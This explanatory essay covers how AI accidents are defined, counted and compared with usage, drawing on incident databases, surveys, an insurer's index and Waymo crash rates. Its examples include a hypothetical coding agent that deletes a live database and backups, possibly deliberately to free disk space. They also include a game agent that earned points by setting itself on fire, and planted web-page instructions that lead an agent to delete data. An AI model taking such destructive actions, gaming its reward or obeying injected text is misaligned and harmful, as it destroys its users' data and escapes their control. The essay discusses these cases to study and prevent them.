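# The rise in AI accidents and the system conditions that surround them

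## What an AI accident is, and two ways to study one

An AI accident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. For example, a driverless car hits a cyclist, police arrest the wrong person because facial-recognition software returned a false match, or a lawyer files a brief that cites cases a chatbot made up. Researchers want to know whether such accidents become more frequent as AI improves and spreads, and how to prevent them. The remedies they propose depend on where they look for an accident's explanation, as a hypothetical example shows.

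### A deleted database

A small online retailer uses a coding agent, a program that writes software and runs commands on the company's computers. One evening an engineer asks it to clear out old test records and goes home. The agent runs a delete command on the live database and erases the customers' orders. In the morning the company finds that its backups were on the same server and were deleted too.

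One way to explain an accident is to look for its root cause, the single fault that led to it. Here, the agent sent a command to the live database instead of the test copy. To keep the agent from repeating the mistake, the company adds an instruction about live databases, or the developer trains the model on similar tasks until the mistake becomes rare.

The other explanation starts from the conditions in which the command ran. The agent had permission to write to the live database. Nobody was watching, and the deletion took effect too quickly for anyone to cancel it. The backups were in the same place as the data. These are system properties, which are lasting features of a system and its surroundings that make accidents more likely or more harmful, whatever sets them off. An engineer who reasons this way may leave the agent unchanged and instead remove the write permission, require a person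 to approve deletions, and move the backups elsewhere.

Both accounts are true, but the repairs protect against different problems. The new instruction guards against one mistake by one agent, while a separate backup would also have saved the orders from a faulty script, an intruder or an engineer's typing error. System repairs have greater drawbacks, though. An agent without write permission can't do part of the job it was bought for, and approvals bring back some of the labour the company hoped to save. Where the same fault keeps producing the same error, correcting that fault may well be the better use of time.

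### The two claims of Williams and Yampolskiy

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) makes the case for looking at system properties in AI. It has the same title as Heather M. Williams's master's thesis in engineering at the University of Louisville. Roman Yampolskiy, who writes on AI safety, sat on the committee that approved the thesis on 20 April 2021. The paper went online three days later. Williams and Yampolskiy published it in the journal *Philosophies* the same year and revised it in 2024.

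They claim that AI accidents are becoming more common as AI technologies become more capable and widespread. They also claim that safety work on present-day systems should look at the properties of the system near an accident instead of seeking a root cause, an approach they take from research on accidents in other hazardous technologies. Before anything goes wrong, they would have an engineer rate properties like the missing delay and the absent observer in the retailer's case.

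*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) makes an earlier, stronger version of the first claim. It lists past failures, generalises from them that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X, and forecasts that both failures and deliberately malevolent incidents will become more frequent and more severe in proportion to capability. The 2021 abstract covers only accidents and how common they are, and it adds ubiquity as a second driver.

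That addition makes the claim more plausible but harder to interpret. If companies run twice as many agents and nothing else changes, they should expect about twice as many deleted databases, even though no agent has become more dangerous. A rising total therefore fits the claim whether or not capability contributes to the rise. To find out what capability contributes, researchers need to know the exposure, meaning the amount of use during which an accident could have happened.

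### Accident, incident, near miss, hazard and misuse

Most databases count AI incidents, a broader category than accidents. An AI incident is any event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, including misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but caused little or no harm. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm.

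Not everyone defines these terms this way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its working definition includes near misses. The two best-known public collections differ on whether to include them.

The AI Incident Database is an archive of news reports, court filings and other public documents about harm from AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm is "alleged" because the editors do not rule on whether every reported fact is true. An AI system is "implicated" if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it, even if the system was not the only or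 main cause. The editors class a danger that has not yet produced an event as an "issue" rather than an incident.

Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. The rule keeps routine events out of the archive, but it also excludes many cases in which a safeguard worked.

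The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets common standards for its member countries, draws its line at actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
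- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If such harm could plausibly follow but has not, they call the situation an AI hazard, a category that explicitly includes near misses. "Use" covers both intentional and unintentional misuse. A serious incident, such as a death, is more severe than an ordinary incident, and a disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD uses the same definitions of incident and hazard for its running collection of news reports.

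Variations on the retailer's case would probably fall out as follows.

| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the orders | Incident | Incident (harm to property) |
| An engineer happens to see the command and cuts the connection in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| The agent's own software blocks the command | Usually not near harm | Hazard, if harm could plausibly have followed |
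| The agent has write permission, and nothing has happened yet | Issue | Hazard |
| A dismissed employee uses the agent to delete the orders | Incident (misuse) | Incident (misuse) |

Two totals with the label "AI incidents" can therefore differ even if their compilers read the same newspapers.

Both schemes work best when something happens at a definite time. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response on ten documented incidents. The criteria were easy to apply to sudden, severe events but harder to apply to harm that builds up through many small interactions, since no single interaction looks serious and nobody can say whether a particular conversation caused the harm. The paper's example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people,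 show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The OECD's wording leaves some room for such cases, because a "series of events" can qualify. The AI Incident Database classifies a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events as an "issue" and does not count it as an incident.

### How much of the early record was accidental

Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. They found malicious intent in 8, about 9%, and concluded that most AI failures are not malicious. In two of the eight, the AI itself could be seen as the malicious agent. Excluding those two leaves 6 incidents, about 6.5% of the 92.

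The other 84 were not necessarily all accidents, because an incident without malice may be a near miss or a harm that the people in charge expected. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* is a separate classification of 100 incidents by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Two annotators coded each incident independently. They labelled 72 incidents accidents, 4 deliberate or expected, and 24 unclear. They separately judged that harm had occurred in 41 of the 100 incidents and nearly occurred in 15, and they could not tell for the other 44.

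The annotators also used a slightly different test from Williams and Yampolskiy, who were looking for malice. They called an incident an accident if the harm arose, or very probably arose, from the system acting in an unexpected way. Deliberate harm was a small part of the record by either test, but a quarter of the cases were unclear, so "about 9%" is more precise than the evidence supports. The figure also dates from the spring of 2021. Atherton and McGregor, writing in October 2026, use voice-cloning scams and deepfakes as standard examples of misuse, so the old ratio can't be assumed to hold today.

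### Is "accident or misuse" a false choice?

Some critics dislike dividing harms into misuse and accidents. Suppose a developer releases a poorly tested system because a rival is about to release one, and people get hurt. The developer did not want anyone hurt, so this is not misuse. But calling it an "accident" makes it sound like bad luck and seems to excuse people who should have known better, and perhaps did. Some people in road safety avoid the word for the same reason and say "crash" or "collision" instead.

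The usual reply is that "accident" describes what people intended and leaves open what they are to blame for. When a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, President Carter appointed a commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island, and the commission assigned a good deal of blame in its report. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a CSET brief from around the same time as Williams and Yampolskiy's paper, also separate accidents from intentional misuse. But they don't use the word to hide negligence, since they name competitive pressure as one of the factors that make accidents more likely and point out that people in past disasters dismissed known risks.

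So the objection is a reason to avoid forms with only two boxes, but not to drop the word. The people who design such forms seem to agree. Atherton and McGregor include harm whether it is accidental, negligent, malicious or "institutionally produced", and treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways to look at one event. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, let a person reporting an incident tick several links between the AI system and the harm, including direct cause, contributing factor, human error, intentional misuse and failure to comply with the law. The retailer could tick both direct cause and human error, since a person had put the backups on the same server.

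Whether someone was negligent is therefore a question to ask about an accident. Competitive pressure is hard to treat as a root cause because it rarely explains why a particular command ran on a particular evening. It is much better described as a system property, because it persists and makes many different failures more likely.

Harm that people foresee but do not want is hard to classify. Arnold and Toner describe social media algorithms that promote conspiracy theories and hate speech because such material holds users' attention. If a company learns this and changes nothing, the harm is no longer unexpected, though the company still does not intend it. The CSET annotators' category "deliberate or expected" would include this case, but a definition based only on intention would count it as an accident.

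### When an agent acts deliberately

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. The model proposes a step, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A chatbot's mistake is wrong text, which usually does harm only when a person acts on it, as when a lawyer files a case that the chatbot invented. Atherton and McGregor therefore do not count a wrong answer as an incident if nobody relies on it. An agent's mistake can be a command that runs before anyone has read it. Williams and Yampolskiy note that every useful AI system has its output connected to some means of control, whether a human decision, a machine or an information system. An agent's output often takes effect without a human decision in between.

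The ordinary sense of "accident" also fits agents poorly. The retailer's agent may have confused two databases, or it may equally have deleted the live one on purpose, as the quickest way to free the disk space that the next step required. Even a deliberate deletion would be an AI accident, because neither the developer nor the engineer intended the loss. Arnold and Toner also count as accidents cases in which a system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. They mention a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire because this earned points.

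The classification depends on whether some person meant the harm to happen, so it doesn't require settling the hard question of whether such a system has intentions in the way a person does. If an outsider plants instructions on a web page that the agent reads, and the agent then deletes the database, the event is misuse because the outsider wanted the orders gone, even though the developer and the engineer are as innocent as before.

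## How AI accidents are counted, and what the counts show

No authority keeps a full register of AI accidents. Most claims that they are increasing rely on two collections of press reports: the AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost entirely automated. Both have grown fast since 2022. Some of that growth is in reports of fraud and other misuse, and some comes from changes in what journalists cover and what editors look for.

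### From an event to an entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. The incident at the retailer whose coding agent deleted the customers' orders would have to pass all six. Somebody must detect the harm, which is easy here because the orders are gone, and then attribute it to AI rather than, say, a failed disk. A record has to exist and reach a person who is willing to report it. A database then has to pick up the report, which must fit that database's definition of an AI incident.

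The retailer would probably not disclose its case. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's written account of harm from its own AI is exactly what opposing lawyers would ask for in a lawsuit. The firms that best understand a failure therefore have the most reason to avoid documenting it. Laws in the European Union and California require some developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only serious ones, and Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires anyone to publish the reports.

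Losses compound from one filter to the next. If each of the six let through half of the cases that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database. Some cases are also more likely to get through than others. A chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media will very likely be recorded, as will a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Mengesha and colleagues describe a case that will not be, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. No single claimant can afford to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

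Incidents reach the AI Incident Database as submissions, usually news articles. By the time of Mengesha and colleagues' paper, the database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most of these people submit what they happen to read, though some run keyword searches. An editor checks each submission against the definition and files all the reports about one event under a single number, the incident ID. This process produces careful records, but it is slow, and the total depends on the reading habits of a small group. The entries also represent different amounts of harm. One recent ID concerns a single patient's stroke, while another covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned over harmless images.

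The OECD monitor starts from a much larger pile. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The OECD's software takes the events that carry an AI-related tag, about 1,000 a day, and handles them as follows:

1. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
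2. The same models read the individual articles. If most of them point to a different label, the event takes that label.
3. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, favouring the higher-ranked outlets in each country.
4. The software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

This procedure works in many languages and doesn't depend on volunteers, but it also produces many entries that a human editor would merge or reject. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A lawsuit filed six months after an accident can therefore look like a second accident. The software also includes stories about general patterns rather than particular events.

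Entries from a few days in September 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* illustrate the problem. Two separate hazard entries, both dated 12 September, record the same public call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. Another hazard entry records a speech by the UN human rights chief. The incidents include attacks by Russian drones with AI guidance, which caused the harm their operators intended.

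Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database did better, with six individual cases among its 12 matches for 2025. The other six were safety tests or composite stories.

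### The totals

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the usual figures. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55% in the last year. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure, and averaged 326 a month over six months. The monthly chart includes only incidents, so the speeches and warnings that the monitor files as hazards should not have inflated the counts.

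The OECD monitor collects 326 incidents a month, or nearly 4,000 a year, about eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025. The January peak may be partly due to one long-running story, because the monitor's four-day window tends to split such stories into separate incidents. Newspapers around the world were then reporting that users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

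The AI Incident Database added 109 IDs from February to April 2026, according to Atherton, one of its editors, and 148 from May to July, which brought the numbering to 1,618. The OECD monitor held about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,533 when its newest entry was dated 1 December, an increase of roughly 24 entries a day. Earlier in the year, Mengesha and colleagues found that hazards made up a little over a third of the monitor's total, so the monitor's newer totals are not counts of harm.

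### Separating accidents from misuse

Williams and Yampolskiy found malice in about 9% of the incidents they reviewed in 2021. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its AI Incident Tracker, which sorts the contents of the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity, now labels about half of all incidents as intentional. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that make images, voices or video account for around half of reported incidents, and deepfake video generators are the largest single category of system.

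According to the AI Incident Database, the tracker has a third label, "other", so not all of the remaining half is labelled unintentional.

An accident-only series would need the unintentional share of incidents for each year. The tracker's written findings mostly give the direction of change rather than figures, but they allow a rough comparison of 2022 with 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 57% of the 2025 incidents to malicious actors, against 35% for the whole database. Of the 362 incidents in 2025, that is about 206 malicious incidents and 156 others. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a *TIME* article that draws on the same tracker, reports an eightfold rise in malicious incidents since 2022, which implies about 26 in that year. It also reports that all incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, so the 2024 total of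 233 implies about 104 incidents in 2022.

| Estimated incidents | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 26 | 206 | 8 times |
| Everything else | 78 | 156 | 2 times |
| Total | 104 | 362 | 3.5 times |

These are rough estimates. The 57% comes from an older version of the tracker, which had classified only about 1,200 incidents and so missed part of 2025. The result doesn't depend much on that figure, since everything else grows by a factor of about 2.2 if the malicious share is 50% and about 1.7 if it is 65%. A bigger problem is that "everything else" includes more than accidents. The same older version tagged 51% of incidents as intentional but put only 35% under malicious actors, so the other categories must include some deliberate harm. The true number of accidents is therefore lower than 156, and it may also have grown more slowly.

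Reports of harm without a malicious actor seem to have roughly doubled in three years. This fits the claim that AI accidents are becoming more common, at least in total number. The trend is much weaker than the one in the headline figure, because misuse accounted for about 70% of that figure's increase.

The most recent entries show a similar mixture. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 IDs from May to July 2026 into ten themes. Scams, political manipulation and synthetic sexual imagery, where somebody usually meant to deceive or abuse, account for 64. Two themes consist mainly of errors: false citations and similar failures in formal records (19), and robots, vehicles and other machines in the physical world (18). The remaining 47 fall under themes that mix deliberate harm and error, such as chatbots and self-harm. Even the clearer themes have exceptions, as the political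 group includes two apparent accidents in which chatbots wrongly told people that authentic war footage was fake or came from somewhere else.

### Does capability show up in the causes?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. At first sight, this counts against Williams and Yampolskiy's expectation that accidents will become more common as AI becomes more capable, because accidents should become rarer if better systems make fewer mistakes.

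A category's share of incidents can fall even as the number of incidents in it rises. Suppose weak capability explained 30 of 100 incidents in one year and 72 of 360 a few years later. Its share would have fallen from 30% to 20%, but the number of such incidents would have more than doubled. A surge in deepfake scams lowers the share of everything else in the database, even if other incidents are as common as before.

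The trend shows that the growth in incidents comes mostly from things AI has learned to do well. Booth contrasts an autonomous vehicle's failure to detect a cyclist, which is a limitation, with deepfakes, which multiplied as they became more convincing and easier to make. Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems reported most often. Since then, deepfake video has been reported more often than all three combined. The counts therefore link capability to harm quite clearly for misuse, but they don't settle whether the same link exists for accidents.

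### How far to trust the tracker's labels

A large language model reads the reports on each incident and assigns the tracker's labels. It has labeled 1,600 incidents, more than a small team could comfortably review, but language models can invent details or misjudge people's intentions.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first test of how well language models classify incidents. Two people with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents independently and then settled their differences. The researchers compared the agreed labels with those of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using. The models did best on the scheme that covers intention, where all eight comfortably beat the two people's initial level of agreement with each other. They did worst on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the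 eight agreed with the human labels less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions for that scheme, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on every scheme.

The update produced a better candidate model, a better prompt and a plan to reclassify the whole database. The reclassification had not yet happened in June, so the update produced no new trends. The split between accidents and misuse depends on the labels for intention, which the revised instructions did not change.

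Ten incidents is a very small sample, and the researchers tuned the prompt on the same ten, so they plan to check it against new cases. Severity labels deserve less confidence than intention labels. The two human reviewers agreed only "fairly" about severity, scoring 0.31 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so matching a second human reviewer on severity is a low standard for the model.

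### How much of the rise is reporting?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents can rise because people report them more readily, because people use AI more, or because a given amount of use leads to harm more often. Separating the last two requires rates per unit of use, but the incident collections themselves offer some evidence about reporting.

The AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events, as Stanford HAI notes, so its totals are too low. If it missed the same share of incidents every year, even nine in ten, its growth rate would still be right. But coverage has changed in several ways, which can distort the growth rate.

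Journalists write far more about AI than they did in 2021, and Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. If newspapers doubled their AI coverage and a fixed fraction of it concerned harm, the incident count would double even if AI caused no more harm than before. The OECD says on the monitor's front page that incidents appear to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. AI news has therefore grown faster than news of AI incidents, and that growth is large enough to account for the whole rise in the incident count.

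The share of AI news that covers accidents could fall even while accidents multiplied, because AI news includes product launches, share prices and speeches, and coverage of those could grow faster. The amount of AI news also doesn't measure how much AI is used. The remark rules out little more than the possibility that harm is taking over the news about AI.

Editors' choices also affect the counts. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election in 2026 and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new IDs concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The Kosovo cluster also suggests that the database misses many incidents in places where no editor has looked.

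Atherton's list also includes a backlog of older events. Of its first 122 entries, 47 describe events from before 2026, the oldest from 2020, and only 41 describe events from May, June or July. Treating the 148 new IDs as three months of incidents would greatly overstate the current pace.

The backlog has the opposite effect on the yearly series, which Stanford HAI says is continually revised. Late additions are counted in the year the event happened, so the most recent year's total always starts out too low. Thirty-seven of the 47 older events date from 2025, and that year's total of 362 was compiled before they were added. The rise from 2024 to 2025 may well have been steeper than 55%, though 2024 will gain some late entries too.

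In November 2024 the OECD replaced its monitor's older machine-learning method with the language models described above, and it has been relabelling earlier entries since. Until it finishes, a change in the monitor's counts around the end of 2024 may come from the switch in method.

Stanford HAI points out that both collections show a sharp increase. But the two probably draw on many of the same news stories, as Mengesha and colleagues observe, so a surge in press interest would raise both counts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a real rise than it seems. Evidence that doesn't come from news reports would be a better check.

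### What companies report about themselves

The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and again in 2025, and Stanford HAI published the results. The survey covered several regions but not China. In both years 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident. Among those, the number of incidents appears to have gone up:

| Incidents per affected organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
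|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

Affected organisations did not clearly have more incidents overall, despite the often quoted jump from 30% to 50%. The share with six or more incidents fell slightly, from 24% to 21%. Counting each organisation at the middle of its band, and the top band as ten, gives an average of about 4.1 incidents before and about 4.2 after. Affected organisations became more alike, with fewer at either end of the range. The bands apply to only 8% of the sample, so a modest number of organisations could have produced the shift.

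It is hard to know which way the survey errs. Its great advantage over the press collections is that companies can include incidents that were never reported in the news. But the answers depend on what business leaders know, and companies were getting better organised to find incidents. Between 2024 and 2025, the share without a responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and more companies put staff with a dedicated AI governance role in charge. A company that starts looking for incidents will find some it would previously have missed. On the other hand, a quarter of respondents in 2025 said their policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier.

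The figure reported by companies stayed at 8% while press-reported incidents rose 55%, but both can be right. Much of the press total consists of scams and fake videos aimed at the public, which a company would have no reason to report as its own. The published results also don't adjust for how much AI each company used.

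## Accidents per unit of use, and how severe they are

The number of accidents in a year depends on how much people use a system and how often that use goes wrong:

accidents = exposure × rate

The rate is the number of accidents per unit of exposure, such as crashes per million miles. Multiplying by mean severity, the average harm that one accident does, gives the total:

total harm = exposure × rate × mean severity

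Both equations are true by definition, but they show how accidents can multiply while each use becomes safer.

Suppose companies run a coding agent like the retailer's a million times in one year, and ten of those runs delete data that somebody needed. Two years later the agent is five times as reliable, but companies run it twenty times as often and trust it with more valuable data.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
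|---|---|---|
| Exposure (runs) | 1 million | 20 million |
| Rate (accidents per million runs) | 10 | 2 |
| Accidents | 10 | 40 |
| Mean severity | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Total harm | $50,000 | $600,000 |

Accidents have quadrupled and total harm has grown twelvefold, but the expected damage per run has fallen from 5 cents to 3. A company deciding whether to use the agent should look at the damage per run, while a regulator deciding how many inspectors to hire has to plan for the $600,000 total. Williams and Yampolskiy's claim that accidents are becoming more common would be true here, and so would the claim that the agent is becoming safer.

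### An index for general-purpose AI

Road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the nearest equivalent for general-purpose AI. The analysis comes from the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The company has an interest in both alarming and reassuring results, because customers must think the risk is worth insuring and insurers must think it is manageable.

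Nobody has counted accidents and uses on the same basis, so the index can't give a rate such as "three accidents per million messages". It compares growth instead. Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in 2023 and averaged the series into one index of incidents and one of usage. The incident index has four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI, the kind behind current chatbots and agents;
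- an OpenAI series, which combines notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, the company's own content moderation, and its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States;
- an Anthropic series, which combines banned accounts with reports to the same centre;
- lawsuits that involve generative or frontier AI, of which people and companies filed 173 from 2023 to 2025.

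The usage index combines five measures: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens (fragments of text or other data) that models process, and business spending on access to models. Trout and colleagues count business spending twice to balance the other four, which mostly reflect consumer use.

By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

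To test whether any one source drove the result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out each of the nine series in turn and then every possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants. With one series left out, it ended between 11.2% and 30.9%. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so the only incident data remaining were the two companies' disclosures. Incidents then rose to 145.8 times their 2023 level, which Trout and colleagues attribute to gaps in the data. Anthropic sent the children's centre no reports in 2023, and OpenAI's figures under the European law begin only in 2024.

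These tests address the choice of series, but they can't detect a bias that all the series share, the most obvious being underreporting. Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists cover a smaller share of incidents as AI becomes routine. To cancel the fall in the ratio, the share of incidents recorded would have to shrink by a factor of 5.1 (1 divided by 0.196), for example from one in ten in 2023 to about one in fifty in 2025. A drop that large seems unlikely for chatbots, which drew heavy press interest in those two years. It is more plausible for agents that work inside companies, where, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how often failures occur.

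The change in the accident rate also depends on how use is measured. Reports in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over the period while business spending grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their starting level. But a dollar doesn't buy a fixed amount of use, because prices per token have fallen. Token counts are also an imperfect measure, because newer models use many tokens "reasoning" before they answer, and Google's figures include AI that runs with every search. The number of ChatGPT users must have grown much more slowly than the other measures, because leaving it out raises the usage index from 19.26 to 33.58, so the improvement would look smaller if measured per user.

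Trout and colleagues could match incidents and usage from the same company in only one case. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell to 87.5% of their 2024 level. OpenAI may also have become better at detecting violations, which would have kept the rate from falling further.

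Most of what the index counts isn't accidental. Account bans and reports of child abuse material mainly record misuse, including attempts that the company stopped before they did harm, and the lawsuits include copyright disputes. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the index mixes very different things and that three yearly points are too few to formally establish a trend. They describe their conclusion that usage is rising much faster than incidents as directional.

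A better guide to accidents is the earlier estimate that reports of harm without a malicious actor about doubled from 2022 to 2025. The rate would have stayed level if use had also doubled, but ChatGPT messages alone grew 5.8-fold in a single year. The comparison is loose because the reports also cover older technologies such as facial recognition, but the reported accident rate of chatbots has very probably fallen.

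### The size of the worst losses

A falling accident rate is less reassuring if each accident does more harm. Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing, citing a series of cases. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that a tribunal later made the airline honour. In 2025 Google faced a lawsuit from Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which alleged that an AI search feature had made up claims about it and cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. By 2026 a growing number of families were suing AI companies over deaths, and Trout and colleagues expect that each such case could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

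The sequence may reflect people's growing reliance on AI in more consequential matters, but it is weak evidence of a trend in severity. Trout and colleagues chose the cases because they were bad, and several are allegations that no court has decided. The sequence also covers only chatbots and similar systems. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, four years before the refund policy case, so AI accidents in general did not begin with small losses.

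The worst accidents can also be expected to get worse as use grows, simply because there will be more accidents. If one accident in a thousand costs more than $10 million, a loss that large will happen about once a decade when there are 100 accidents a year, and about once a year when there are 1,000. The record loss would keep rising even if the typical accident stayed the same. To show that accidents are becoming more severe, researchers would need the average loss per accident in each year, or at least the share of accidents above some fixed size. Nobody has published either for general-purpose AI.

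Harm per unit of use is the accident rate times mean severity. On the index, the rate fell to 0.196 of its earlier level, so mean severity would have had to rise 5.1-fold to cancel the whole improvement. Total harm would then have grown as fast as usage, about 19-fold. If severity had stayed the same, total harm would still have risen 3.77-fold.

A few large losses could produce a 5.1-fold rise in the average cost of an accident. For example, if every accident were an invented refund policy that cost $1,000, replacing one in a thousand with a $4.1 million wrongful-death settlement would raise the average to about $5,100.

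Insurers worry about such distributions because they can learn little about the average from a long run of ordinary years. Trout and colleagues add that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could harm thousands of businesses at once. They cite the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as a precedent, when a failure at one software supplier cost the United States an estimated tens of billions of dollars. Such an event would account for most of the total harm, but it would barely change the number of accidents if a database recorded it as one entry.

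### Self-driving cars, where the miles are known

The data on cars come closest to covering every term in the equation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

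| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo counts every crash of these kinds, whoever was at fault. The serious category contains about three crashes, against 58 that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. Chance alone can't explain the gap, because even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, would put the rate some 85% below the human one. Three crashes are too few to draw a separate conclusion about deaths. Waymo leaves a crash out of the serious category until it has obtained the police report.

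Waymo's rate of airbag crashes also seems to have improved with experience. It reported 34 in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, and has had roughly 46 in the 200 million miles since, or 0.23 per million. Some of that drop may reflect a different mix of cities as Waymo expanded. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 220 million miles, the same figure as in an earlier update and in the latest one. At a constant 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the 50 million miles Waymo added between April and June 2026 would have brought about 34 more injury crashes, which would look like a worsening record to anyone who read only the totals.

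#### Choosing the human baseline

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, used the same approach at 56.7 million miles.

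How Waymo compares with human drivers depends heavily on the city. Waymo has 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles, 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. Human drivers' rates vary much more between cities, with 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Using a national average for human drivers would therefore overstate Waymo's advantage over local drivers in some cities and understate it in others.

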